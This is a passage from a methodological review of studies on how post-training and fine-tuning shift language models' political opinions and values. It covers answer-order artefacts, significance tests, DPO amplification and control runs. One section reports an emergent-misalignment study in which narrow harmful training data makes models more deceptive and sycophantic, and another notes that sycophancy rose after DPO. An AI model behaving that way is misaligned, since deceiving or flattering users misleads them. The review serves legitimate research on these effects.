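(The counts are reconstructions. The paper gives percentages, which it describes as shares of the answered questions, but they match its other statistics only as shares of all 46. Among the questions it answered, the Falcon base model gave 41% conservative answers, not the 37% in the paper.)

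The shift passes the order test because the researchers used both orders for both checkpoints and also checked each base model separately. Each base model's most common answer was the same in both orders on more than 85% of questions, compared with 0% for a model that answered by position alone and about 50% for one that answered at random. At 85%, position could have decided the base model's answer on at most seven of the 46 questions. Qwen's conservative answers fell by 12, too many for position bias in the base model to explain, but Llama's fell by only four, which such bias could explain.

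The researchers had planned to include a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, but excluded it because its base version always chose whichever option came first, "Support" or "Oppose". Combining its answers from the two orders would have left it with no position on any question, and so near the centre of the scale. Any left-leaning assistant made from it would then have seemed to move left, which would have looked like a fourth confirmation.

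Other studies may include base models like this one without noticing, because averaging over the two answer orders makes them look moderate. Researchers need to report how often each base model gives the same answer in both orders, which studies that used only one order can't do. Post-training doesn't always fix the problem. When Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the answers for post-trained assistants, Mistral Nemo had an agreement of about 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while most of the others scored above 0.8.

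The order test also can't detect a preference for the word "Support", which would put a base model near the centre if about half of the proposals were conservative. This preference can't fully explain the results of all three base models, because models that supported everything would all have the same share of conservative answers, and these had 26%, 41% and 47%. It could explain one of the results, but checking that would require reversed versions of the proposals.

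### How strong the evidence is for each model

The paper gives the shifts as point estimates, but the counts of conservative answers allow a rough check. A sign test looks only at the questions on which the two versions of a model disagree, and asks whether they split more unevenly than coin flips would. We don't know how many questions moved each way, only the net change, so each model has a range of possible p-values. (The calculation ignores the few questions that only one version answered.)

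For Qwen, the p-value is 0.04 in the least favourable case, where 21 answers moved left and nine moved right, and 0.0005 in the most favourable. For Falcon, it ranges from 0.008 to 0.17. For Llama, it would be 0.125 even if four answers moved left and none moved right. So on the 2022 questions, only Qwen's shift is significant in every case. These p-values are also somewhat optimistic, because the 46 questions cover only eight topics and answers on the same topic may move together. The 2024 results point the same way for all three models, but they are not an independent replication because many of the topics are the same.

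Aldahoul and colleagues also report that instruction tuning made the models' views more consistent. They code each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1 and calculate the variance, which fell from 1.00 to 0.63 for Qwen. But the variance of such answers depends only on the share that are conservative, and it falls as that share moves away from 50% in either direction. The reported gain in consistency is therefore another measure of the same shift to the left.

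One of the paper's captions attributes the partisan pattern to instruction tuning and "not pretraining". That is too strong for the largest model, Llama, whose base version already had almost two-thirds of the tuned version's score in 2022. Larger base models may follow the questions better and so show more of the lean they already have. If so, part of the bigger shifts in the smaller models comes from learning to answer, but three models are too few to tell.

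### Which stage the change comes from

Most developers publish only the models from before and after post-training, but OLMo 3 has public checkpoints after each stage. Researchers have used the checkpoints of its 7-billion-parameter version to rank 265 values. They gave each checkpoint 43,960 requests that each forced a trade-off between two values, and another language model scored how far the reply favoured each value. They used these scores to rank the values for each checkpoint, much as chess ratings rank players by their results.

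The ranking of values changed most during supervised instruction tuning and DPO, and least during the final reinforcement learning, which used only rewards that a program can check. Instruction tuning raised values related to safety, such as sensitivity to trauma, and DPO lowered them again. Resampling suggested that the rankings were stable, so noise in the test is unlikely to explain the large changes. Resampling doesn't show whether a second training run would produce the same changes, or whether the scoring model treats all the checkpoints' styles alike. The ranking is also relative, so a value can fall just because others rose.

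Refusals may explain much of this movement. For some values, the top-scoring reply was nearly always a refusal. For example, a model could show respect for intellectual property by declining a request. A checkpoint that refuses more will therefore score higher on dozens of values at once. When the researchers rewrote the test to avoid refusals, the changes in values still tracked the old refusal scores, though less closely. Something broader than refusing seems to have changed, but it looks more like one general shift in caution than 265 separate changes.

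Other studies of OLMo 3 disagree about which stage matters because they measure different things. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a model of risky choice to several versions and found no systematic effect of either stage. However, it reports only point estimates and no equivalence bound, and one parameter of the 7B Instruct model fell from 2.40 to 1.50 during DPO when the options were implicit.

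*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) does give intervals, based on about 7,680 trials per stage. It tested how well OLMo 3 distinguishes coherent descriptions of a source's methods from incoherent ones. The text describes a steady improvement from 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.61 at the end, but the table shows that the score first fell to 0.39 after DPO. The intervals were 0.42 to 0.47 before DPO and 0.37 to 0.42 after it. The overall gain is still far larger than the sampling error.

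Even precise intervals at every stage would not identify a cause. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from what it inherited. DPO might lower safety values in OLMo 3 only because fine-tuning had just raised them. Stages also differ in both data and method. In the sycophancy study, running DPO on one part of OLMo 3's preference data produced less sycophancy than running it on another part, so DPO alone is at best a partial explanation. Separating these explanations requires new training runs, such as those in *Value Drifts*.

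### Changes in how the model answers

The step from base model to assistant is the hardest to interpret because the model is learning to answer questions while its opinions may also be changing. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* always begins with supervised fine-tuning because models without it do not reliably put an option number where the answer should be. Performance on unrelated tasks also improves sharply at this step. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the OLMo 2 base model failed to recall information from its prompt in 194 of 400 cases, compared with 58 after fine-tuning, and later stages hardly changed this. A value shift that appears entirely in the first step may therefore partly reflect improved competence.

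Researchers often hide the problem by dropping unusable answers. In OpinionQA, some base models put only about 30% of their probability on the listed answers, and Santurkar and colleagues rescaled that share to 100%. They also left out the option to refuse, which received 13.7% of davinci's probability on the answer options but only 2.0% of text-davinci-003's. The comparison therefore uses a small and perhaps unrepresentative share of the base model's likely responses, but nearly all of the post-trained model's.

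Excluding refusals can make a model's opinions appear to shift when they haven't. Suppose a base model supports 50 of 100 proposals and opposes the other 50. After post-training it has the same opinions but declines to answer 30 of the questions on which it would have said "oppose". Its support among answered questions rises from 50% to 71%. A simple safeguard is to calculate support twice, counting all the refusals first as "oppose" and then as "support". This gives a range of 50% to 80%, which includes the original 50%.

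The main result of Aldahoul and colleagues holds whichever way the missing answers would have gone. The Falcon base model gave no valid answer to five of the 46 questions from 2022, and the tuned version gave none to four. Depending on the missing answers, the share of conservative answers fell by between 9 and 28 points for Falcon and between 26 and 28 points for Qwen. But the share of questions a model answers depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked assistants to answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter, the tuned Llama 3.1 70B took a side on only 75% of questions, and several Gemini models took a side on almost none.

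The checkpoints also differ in the prompts they are used to. Developers train assistants on conversations with special markers around each turn, while base models have mostly seen plain text. Giving both the same plain text puts the assistant in an unfamiliar situation, but giving each its usual format changes the prompt as well as the model. A researcher can measure the effect of the format by running the assistant both ways. In the main comparison, rewording the voter prompt had a sizeable effect on some of the assistants. Averaged over three rewordings, agreement with the original answers was 0.86 for Qwen, 0.62 for Llama and 0.52 for Falcon, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

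### What released models can establish

Every released assistant comes from one training run, so these studies cannot estimate training-run variance. A leftward shift in several model families is some evidence against chance, because random variation would be unlikely to move them all in the same direction. That evidence is weaker if developers use each other's models to produce training data. For example, half of the preference pairs that OLMo 3's developers made for DPO consist of answers from two Qwen3 models.

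Some conclusions still hold. The tuned Qwen 2.5 7B answers these survey questions clearly more liberally than its base model does, in both answer orders and however one counts the missing answers. Falcon 3 very probably shifts in the same direction. The open-ended answers in *Hidden Persuaders* point the same way and have different weaknesses, since they involve no answer letters or forced choice. The finding that finished assistants lean left doesn't depend on comparisons with base models. All the assistants that Aldahoul and colleagues placed on the voter scale were on the Democratic side.

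The size of the shift is much less certain because it depends on the base model's starting position, which is the measurement most likely to be an artefact. A three-point move from the centre could mean that the model changed its position, learned to express a lean it already had, or acquired a position where it had none. The difference hardly matters to someone using the assistant, but it largely determines whether post-training can be said to have changed the model's values.

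## Experiments that train a model and track its opinions

Researchers who train a model themselves know what data they used and can save checkpoints during training. They can also train copies of one base model on different data and compare the results. The value shifts they report range from almost zero to nearly the full scale. Sampling error hardly matters for the largest shifts, but it could explain many of the small ones.

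### Fine-tuning followed by preference optimization

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They began with supervised fine-tuning on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and responses. Then they applied PPO, DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. The preference pairs came from two popular public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

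At checkpoints throughout training, the models gave open-ended answers to 550 contentious questions, and GPT-4o scored the stance of their answers. The questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, came from prompts written by people in 75 countries. As a check, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 25,000 of the answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time.

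For each training stage, the researchers report the size of the shift, which they call drift magnitude, and the drift time. Drift time is the share of training steps that pass before a stance's average probability comes within the 95% confidence interval around its highest or lowest value.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers a lot and quickly. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 38 points, with a drift time of 9%. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only one point and the supportive share by 15. These shifts match the training data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. But 62% of the neutral WildChat conversations in a sample were refusals, so much of the apparent neutrality may be a habit of declining to answer.

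### Are the later changes minimal?

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization then caused "minimal to no value drift". Their main table gives these changes after training on UltraFeedback, in percentage points of support, neutrality and opposition:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5, −5, +1 | +7, −13, +6 | +11, −10, 0 |
| Immigration | +11, −10, 0 | +2, −12, +10 | +18, −17, −1 |
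| Climate change | +20, −18, −1 | +1, −10, +10 | +27, −24, −3 |

Each figure comes from 50 questions with five answers each, as in the worked example about policy X, where the 95% interval was ±8.6 points. Of the 27 changes, 15 are larger than 8.6 points, while chance alone would produce one or two that large.

The shares of the three stances always add up to 100%, so a gain for one must lower at least one other, and the 27 changes are not separate pieces of evidence. Eight of the nine combinations of topic and method include a change of more than 8.6 points.

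The 8.6-point margin also depends on assumed variances, because the paper doesn't report variances for the changes. If the scores before and after training were uncorrelated, the margin would be 15.7 points, and six changes would exceed it. Applying a Bonferroni correction for 27 comparisons to the 8.6-point margin raises it to 13.6 points, and the same six changes exceed it. These six changes come from three shifts (SimPO on immigration, SimPO on climate change and PPO on climate change), which are therefore hard to attribute to sampling error. None of these margins includes variance between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

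Support rose and neutrality fell in all nine combinations. This suggests that preference optimization made the model take sides more often, though the evidence is weaker than it looks because the nine seem to share a starting checkpoint. "Minimal" is fair compared with the 38 points from WildChat, but it doesn't fit SimPO's 27 points on climate change, which is more than the 15 points on immigration that the paper cites as an effect of Alpaca.

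The small entries also do not show that nothing changed. With the assumed variances, even an entry of zero has an equivalence bound of about seven points, so it cannot rule out a smaller change. Short drift times are also weak evidence, because the interval around a single checkpoint's score could easily extend ten points, and a smaller drift would then count as complete from the start.

### Training on opposite answers

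The researchers think the changes were small because the preferred and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had another model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting responses and others to prefer the opposing ones.

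This time, DPO produced shifts too large for sampling error on 50 questions to explain. In the version of Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, support for abortion rose by 84 points when the data favoured it, and opposition rose by 90 points when the data opposed it.

Comparing mirrored runs like these is also better than comparing a model before and after training, because subtracting one run's change from the other's removes whatever they have in common, such as learning to take sides. On family and relationship values, DPO raised support by 21 points when the data favoured support and by 18 points when the data favoured opposition, so only three of the 21 points depended on which opinion the data favoured.

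The explanation fits SimPO and PPO less well. The UltraFeedback table seems to describe the same Llama model, although its caption doesn't name one. If so, SimPO raised the model's support for climate action by 27 points on UltraFeedback and by 24 on data that always favoured the supporting response. PPO raised it by 20 points on UltraFeedback and by only 5 on the other data. Chance differences between training runs may have contributed to these results, but we can't tell how much without repeated runs.

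Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that PPO largely preserves the values learned in fine-tuning. This holds for the models they first trained on WildChat, but not for a model they first trained on Alpaca. Their appendix shows that PPO raised that model's opposition by 16 to 54 points across the 11 topics when the data favoured opposition. The average was 36 points, compared with 27 for DPO. The appendix prints these same drift magnitudes for both Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong, but PPO did not preserve the values of whichever model the numbers belong to.

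### Eleven mixtures of two groups' opinions

The experiments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* vary the training opinions in finer steps. The researchers selected OpinionQA questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, have majority answers on opposite sides of the scale. They wrote 25 rewordings of half of these questions for training and kept the other half to test whether the opinions carried over. They made 11 versions of the training data, in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer rises from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. The other examples give the second group's answer.

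They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on each mixture along five paths: supervised fine-tuning alone, or fine-tuning followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In the longer paths, only the last stage used an unbalanced mixture.

The base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, so the researchers did not score them and compared the trained models with each other instead. This avoids relying on a base model's score, which is the weakest measurement in studies of released models.

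The agreement score is the number of answers that match the first group's majority, divided by the number that match either group's. After fine-tuning, Llama's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the mixture of training examples. The amplification score is how far the agreement score exceeds the group's share of those examples. If 70% of the examples are Democratic and the agreement score is 0.85, amplification is 15 points.

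Amplification, averaged over the eight unbalanced mixtures between the extremes, was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and type of group (party, education or religion). For fine-tuning alone, it ranged from 13 to 17 points. On questions left out of training, it was negative in 43 of the 45 combinations, so the opinions carried over only in weakened form.

The researchers repeated the party experiments with two additional random seeds. For a given mixture, the agreement score typically had a standard deviation of 1 to 8 points between runs, depending on the model and path. This is much smaller than the effect of changing the mixture from 0% to 100%, but it matters when comparing single checkpoints. In the most variable case, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than ten points about a third of the time. If the stance probabilities that Bhatia and colleagues measured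 varied by five points between runs, their margin of error would grow from 8.6 points to 13.

### What a calibrated model would score

Suppose 70% of the training examples for every question give the Democratic answer, and a model learns to give that answer a probability of 0.7. The amplification score counts only the model's most likely answer, which is always the Democratic one. Agreement is therefore 1.0 and amplification is 30 points, even though the model has reproduced the training mixture exactly.

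Averaged over the eight mixtures, such a model would have an amplification of 25 points. If the researchers split the 25 rewordings of each question at random, the smaller group would by chance have the majority on a few questions, which would lower the average to about 21. The 13 to 17 points observed for supervised fine-tuning are below both figures, so they are no evidence that fine-tuning amplified the imbalance.

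This null suits supervised fine-tuning, because its training objective rewards a model for matching the proportions in the data. DPO has a different objective. If a share p of the comparisons prefer one answer to another, the DPO loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds between the two answers by

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

where β is a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With p at 0.7 and β at 0.1, the value used here, the factor is about 4,800. DPO therefore pushes the model towards near-certainty, which is genuine amplification. A slight imbalance is enough, since 14 rewordings against 11 already give a factor of 11. This may be why DPO made the models so confident even on balanced data. On a scale from 0 for evenly spread probabilities to 1 for certainty, confidence was below 0.25 after fine-tuning alone and about 0.7 once DPO followed.

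The researchers recognised that counting only the top answer discards information, and they repeated the analysis with full distributions. Their second agreement score is

½ + (d₂ − d₁)/(2d₁₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the model's answers to those of the first and second groups, and d₁₂ is the distance between the groups. Amplification shrank on all five paths, most of all for fine-tuning alone, but it remained positive.

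The check addresses only part of the objection. The training examples always give a group's majority answer, but the score compares the model with real groups, whose members disagree. Suppose the first group splits 80 to 20 on a two-option question and the second splits 20 to 80. If 70% of the training examples come from the first group, a calibrated model gives that group's majority answer 70% of the time. This puts it 10 points from the first group and 50 from the second, and the groups are 60 points apart. Its score is therefore 50/60, or 0.83, which counts as 13 points of amplification. The artefact grows as the groups become more alike, and on many of these questions their answers were similar. A simpler test would compare the probability a model gives each answer with that answer's share of the training data.

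### Opinions or option numbers

The main results come from models that the researchers trained and tested with numbered options in one order. When they reversed the order of the answers but kept the numbers in place, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, and more Democratic training data led to less agreement with Democrats. They infer that the models had learned preferences for option numbers. They treat this as prompt sensitivity and do not average over the two orders, although averaging would have cancelled much of the measured shift.

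The preference for certain answer numbers also affected WinoGrande, an unrelated two-option test of common sense. The correct answer was "1" for 51% of the questions used, but the share of "1" answers ranged from 13% to 95% across the models trained on opinions. The training data could easily have taught this habit, because on 67% of the religion questions used for training, evangelical Protestants' majority answer had a higher number than everyone else's. A model trained on evangelical answers therefore also learned to pick higher numbers. The same habit could make opinions appear to carry over to new questions.

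### Deliberate shifts

When researchers try to change a particular value, they know in advance which way the answers should move, and sampling error is often a minor concern. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken a chosen value in three models. They had each model rate 594 short statements on a scale from 1 to 6. Each statement expressed one of ten values, such as security or achievement. They then changed the ratings for the chosen value to 1, left the others alone and fine-tuned the model on the result. For comparison, they fine-tuned a control on the unchanged ratings.

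The models were tested on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the value at stake, the verdict expected from someone who cares a lot about that value, and the verdict expected from someone who cares little about it. For example, someone who cares a lot about security would be expected to approve of refusing a friend a large loan. The score is the change in probability of the "cares little" verdict, minus the change for the "cares a lot" verdict, plus half the change for a neutral verdict. It can range from −200 to +200 points.

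Lowering the ratings for security raised Qwen3 8B's score by 61 points over 500 posts. Even if the scores for individual posts varied as much as the scale allows, the standard error would be less than nine points.

The smaller shifts are harder to interpret, because a model can score above zero without changing sides. Suppose a model gives each side a probability of 45% and the neutral verdict 10%, and fine-tuning changes these to 35%, 35% and 30%. Its score rises by ten points, although it has only become more neutral. The average gains were 5 points for Falcon3 7B and 11 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a drift towards neutrality could account for much of them. Qwen's 61-point gain is too large to explain this way, since an even move from both sides to neutral can add at most 50 points.

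Nie and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which obscure one of their results. Lowering the ratings for conformity moved all three models by two to four points in the wrong direction, with p-values of 0.99 or more. A two-sided test would give p-values of 0.02 or less, so these shifts are significant. Trying to shift a model's values does not always work. When the researchers used DPO or adjusted the models' internal activity directly, the average gains were between −4 and +1 points.

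### Incidental shifts

Most claims about post-training concern shifts that nobody intended. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, studied one in a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already learned from 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general instructions and another on 5,000 coding tasks. They then asked each model 30 English questions involving animals, three times each, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score the answers for compassion. Paired t-tests gave these results:

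| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions minus starting model | −24.6 | −32.8 to −16.4 |
| Coding minus starting model | +5.0 | −4.9 to +14.8 |
| Coding minus general instructions | +29.6 | +19.3 to +39.8 |

Thirty questions are enough to detect a drop this large, because the standard error is only four points and the minimum detectable shift is about 11. The results also give some support to the paper's other main claim, that coding preserves compassion, because the interval for that comparison excludes a drop of more than about five points. But the interval includes a rise of up to 15 points, so it doesn't show that coding left the score unchanged.

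However, the intervals leave out variance between training runs, since the paper reports one run for each dataset. The model trained on general instructions may also have lost ability more broadly, as Seawell and colleagues acknowledge. It scored 22% on the test's control questions, compared with 56% for the starting model, and two of its 20 inspected answers were partly garbled. When they repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning, the coding model again scored higher (30% compared with 15%, p = 0.01), but the two runs used different reward models as well as different data.

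A second test, on moral reasoning in general, shows that an interval can miss large differences between evaluations. On the test's 67 English questions, the coding model scored 25.5 points higher than the other model in one evaluation and 2.8 points higher in another. The p-value for the smaller gap implies a standard error of about 2.3 points, so sampling error can't explain the discrepancy. Something else, such as the scoring or the settings, must have differed, but the paper doesn't identify it. The paper attributes the missing effect in the multilingual version of the test mainly to the Hindi questions, although the English gap had almost vanished too. The result on animals was more consistent, with a gap of 32.1 points in a repeat evaluation.

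Incidental shifts can also be very small. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* used pairs of models with opposite leanings as teachers. The teachers answered questions about general knowledge, common sense and maths, but no opinion questions, and smaller student models trained on the answers. The paired teachers' agreement scores differed by an average of 63 points on the questions covered in their training. Their students' scores differed by 4 to 6 points for Llama and OLMo models and by 1.5 points for Qwen models.

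Each of these averages covers 45 pairs of students. If a student's score varied by four points from run to run, which is within the range of the seed experiments, the average would have a standard error of at least 0.8 points. The Llama and OLMo gaps are therefore probably real, while the Qwen gap could be chance. With a single pair of students and the same variation between runs, the minimum detectable shift would be 16 points, however many questions the researchers asked.

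## Control runs: training on neutral data and repeating the same training

The noise in those student models comes from the training, so researchers can measure it only by training more models. In a control run, they fine-tune the same starting model with the same procedure on data without the content under study. In a repeat run, they use the original data again with a different random seed.

Suppose fine-tuning on political essays raises a model's support for policy X by 12 points, and fine-tuning another copy on cookery articles raises it by 9. Both shifts may be real, but the politics in the essays can account for only three points. As with mirrored runs, the starting model's score cancels out of this comparison, but the comparison is noisier because both fine-tuned models' scores vary by chance from run to run. If repeats of either kind of training vary with a standard deviation of two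 points, the gap between one essay model and one cookery model has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a three-point gap could easily be chance.

### Neutral data that moved political scores

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuning on neutral data shifted models' scores about as often as fine-tuning on political data did. The researchers fine-tuned four post-trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight datasets, one neutral and one political for each of four tasks: classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation. They gave every model the test under ten wordings of the instructions and eight combinations of decoding settings, such as temperature, which control how a model turns its probabilities into text. This gave 80 possible results per model. They discarded a test if the model did not answer every proposition, which left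 2,693 of a possible 2,880 results.

They then compared each fine-tuned model with its starting model and counted the differences that were significant at the 0.01 level:

| Axis | After neutral data | After political data |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Economic | 11 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

They found the same pattern on a second political quiz, 8 Values, and concluded that the models' scores change regardless of what the training data contains.

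The first problem is that the 80 results are not independent. They come from one training run, and the researchers found that the decoding settings hardly mattered, so the eight results for one wording may be nearly identical. If they correlate at 0.5, the design effect is 4.5 and the 80 results carry as much information as about 18 independent ones. A difference that only just reached the 0.01 level would then have a p-value of about 0.22. The largest effects, including the shift in Mistral's economic score, would still be significant after this correction, but the researchers don't report how many of the 50 significant differences are near the threshold.

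The counts also don't test whether political and neutral data have different effects. Suppose a neutral dataset moves a model one point to the left and a political one moves it three points to the right. If both shifts are significant, the table counts them as equal. A direct test would subtract one fine-tuned model's score from the other's, and it would probably have found a difference for at least one pair. On the social axis, neutral classification data changed Gemma's score only marginally (p = 0.04), while political classification data changed it much more (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁴). If the three models' results were about equally variable, the two fine-tuned models were at least five standard errors apart, or more than two after the correction for repeated settings.

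Even taken at face value, the counts come from too few comparisons to show that the two kinds of data have equal effects. Neutral data caused significant shifts in 26 of 32 comparisons and political data in 24 of 32. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 11 percentage points higher for political data to 23 points higher for neutral data. A sign-flip test that treats each task as one unit couldn't find a significant difference even if one existed, because with four tasks its p-value can't fall below 0.125.

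The researchers fine-tuned three copies of each model on one dataset, SciSumm, using different seeds. They found no significant differences between the copies and decided that they did not need to repeat the training on the other seven datasets. If they used the same tests here as elsewhere in the paper, this is stronger evidence than most non-significant results, because those tests exaggerate significance. But it covers only one dataset, and random variation may be larger on others, such as smaller ones.

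The study gives good evidence that comparing a trained model only with its starting model can't show that the content of the data caused a shift. It doesn't establish that political content makes no difference.

### Controls that stayed near zero

Other researchers have found much smaller changes in their control runs. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 such datasets, many consisting of wrong advice on subjects such as medicine, finance or law. For 12 of the 13, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers.

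They tested every model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. From a bank of 3,202 questions, they used only those outside the subject of the model's training, which left between half and nearly all of the bank. For each behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. A rise from 20% to 40%, for example, gives a Δ of 0.25.

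Averaged over all eight behaviours, the harmful datasets had a mean Δ of 0.233. The 104 control models had a mean of −0.023 and a standard deviation of 0.063. One control, Ministral-3-14B fine-tuned on secure code, reached 0.275, which is higher than the average for the harmful datasets. No other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code is the only control dataset that does not reuse its harmful counterpart's prompts. Domingues and colleagues suggest that training on code in general may have caused part of the shift. Random variation between training runs could also have caused it, and they can't tell which because they trained each model only once on each dataset.

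Individual controls can shift even when their mean shift is near zero. The sampling error for one fine-tuned model is probably at most about 0.02 in either direction, judging by the intervals the paper reports for averages over 13 datasets. The shifts have a standard deviation of 0.063, so if they were roughly normally distributed, well over half of the controls would fall outside that margin. The Political Compass study counted any significant shift, whatever its size or direction, and by that standard these controls might have looked just as unstable. The two studies differ more in how they summarise the effects of neutral training than in the effects they found.

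The behaviours also differ in how far benign data could lower their rates. Most of the models almost never expressed hostility to humans or wrote abusive content before training, but they gave deceptive answers about half the time. The controls had an average Δ of −0.114 for deception, so the size of the reported effect depends on the baseline. Harmful data raised deception by 0.429 relative to the starting models and by 0.543 relative to the controls.

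The paper argues that random variation in training cannot explain the gap between a harmful model and its control because both used the same seed, but an appendix describes them as having different seeds. Even a shared seed would not rule out random variation. It gives both runs the same starting values and order of examples, but they train on different answers, so the same random choices can help one and hurt the other. Like pairing questions, sharing a seed reduces noise only to the extent that the random variation in the two runs is correlated, and measuring that correlation takes several pairs of runs, each pair with its own seed.

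The number of controls makes up for the lack of repeated runs in the main result. If chance alone often raised Δ to 0.2, more than one of the 104 controls would have reached it. The lack of repeats matters more for the paper's ranking of models by how easily they become misaligned. Four models have average scores between 0.197 and 0.236. The paper treats only one neighbouring pair in the whole ranking as tied, because its intervals account only for the choice of questions. If just half of the controls' spread comes from chance, each model's average over 13 datasets has a standard error of about 0.009, three times the published value, and none of the gaps between neighbours in this group of four would be significant.

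### A balanced dataset that was not neutral

Choosing a control for a political dataset is harder, because it isn't obvious what neutral political data would be. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* took 200 technical questions about economics and had a Claude model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, and did the same with Gemma 3 12B. The balanced version serves as the control. They then tested the models on subjects absent from the training data, such as criminal justice, health and cultural taste:

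| Measure | Starting model | Balanced | Right-leaning | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shift in open answers | 0 | −0.05 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4.1, share of left-coded choices | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1, Political Compass economic score | −8.38 | −3.50 | −4.00 | −10.00 |
| Gemma, shift in open answers | 0 | −0.060 | −0.039 | +0.087 |
| Gemma, share of left-coded choices | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

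(A language model scored the open answers from 0 for right-wing to 1 for left-wing, so negative shifts are to the right.)

The balanced data moved both models to the right on every measure. The control accounts for a quarter of the right-leaning model's shift on GPT-4.1's open answers and all of it on the Political Compass Test. Training on right-leaning economics moved the economic score 4.4 points to the right of the starting model, while training on balanced economics moved it 4.9 points. The half-point difference is less than one proposition can contribute. On Gemma's open answers, the balanced model is also further right than the right-leaning one.

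The control also changes how to interpret the paper's finding that training on dry economics makes a model more willing to express extreme views. On 85 prompts about subjects such as race science and antisemitism, the starting model's average extremity was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the right-leaning model's was 0.40. The balanced model scored 0.29, so more than half of the increase occurred without any right-leaning answers.

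The researchers think that balanced economics still leans right compared with GPT-4.1. That is plausible, but the style of the answers seems to matter too. When they rewrote the balanced answers in an ordinary assistant's conversational tone but kept the arguments, the shift in GPT-4.1's open answers shrank from −0.05 to −0.02. A Gemma model trained on scientific answers about food safety, with no economics, also moved right by 0.032, about half as far as the balanced economics model. All these models started slightly left of the midpoint and moved toward it. Training on dry, factual prose may simply make a model take sides less often.

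Comparing the left-leaning and right-leaning models doesn't require deciding what counts as balanced. The left-leaning model is further left on every row of the table, by 0.40 in GPT-4.1's open answers and by six points on the Political Compass Test. The two datasets share their questions and style but differ in the slant of their answers, so the slant very probably causes the gap. The paper's results don't establish with much confidence how far each dataset moved the model from where neutral training would have left it. The paper also reports no repeated runs, so the differences between the balanced and right-leaning models may be partly due to chance.

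A control run can also appear to change a model less than it does. In the forced-choice test, the right-coded answer at first always came before the left-coded one. With that order, balanced training changed GPT-4.1's share of left-coded choices by only −0.01. When the researchers averaged over both orders, the change was −0.10. The original order had hidden the shift because the starting model favoured the first option more than the balanced model did. The paper mentions reversing the answer order only for GPT-4.1, so Gemma's forced-choice results may contain a similar error.

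The paper uses two other baselines, which rule out different explanations. One is a set of 46 neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. If fine-tuning had shifted the political scores of answers on every topic, the scores on these questions would have moved too. They moved by −0.02 for the right-leaning model and +0.05 for the left-leaning one, far less than the scores on the political questions. But when the researchers used the same 46 questions in their food-safety experiments, scoring how scientific or credulous the answers sounded, the shifts ranged from −0.27 to +0.59. Questions that are neutral for one measure may not be neutral for another, since an answer about jigsaw puzzles has no obvious politics but does have a style of reasoning.

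The other baseline involves no training. The researchers put five of the training examples in GPT-4.1's prompt, told it to continue in the same style and values, and repeated this with five random selections. Averaged over ten subjects, the left-leaning examples moved its answers by +0.15, about three-quarters of the shift from fine-tuning. The right-leaning examples moved its answers by −0.01, compared with −0.20 from fine-tuning, and on criminal justice the answers moved 0.11 to the left. So a few examples in the prompt are enough to produce most of the leftward shift, while the rightward shift depends on training. This baseline can't replace a control fine-tune because it doesn't show what training on other data would have done.

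### Measuring the same model twice

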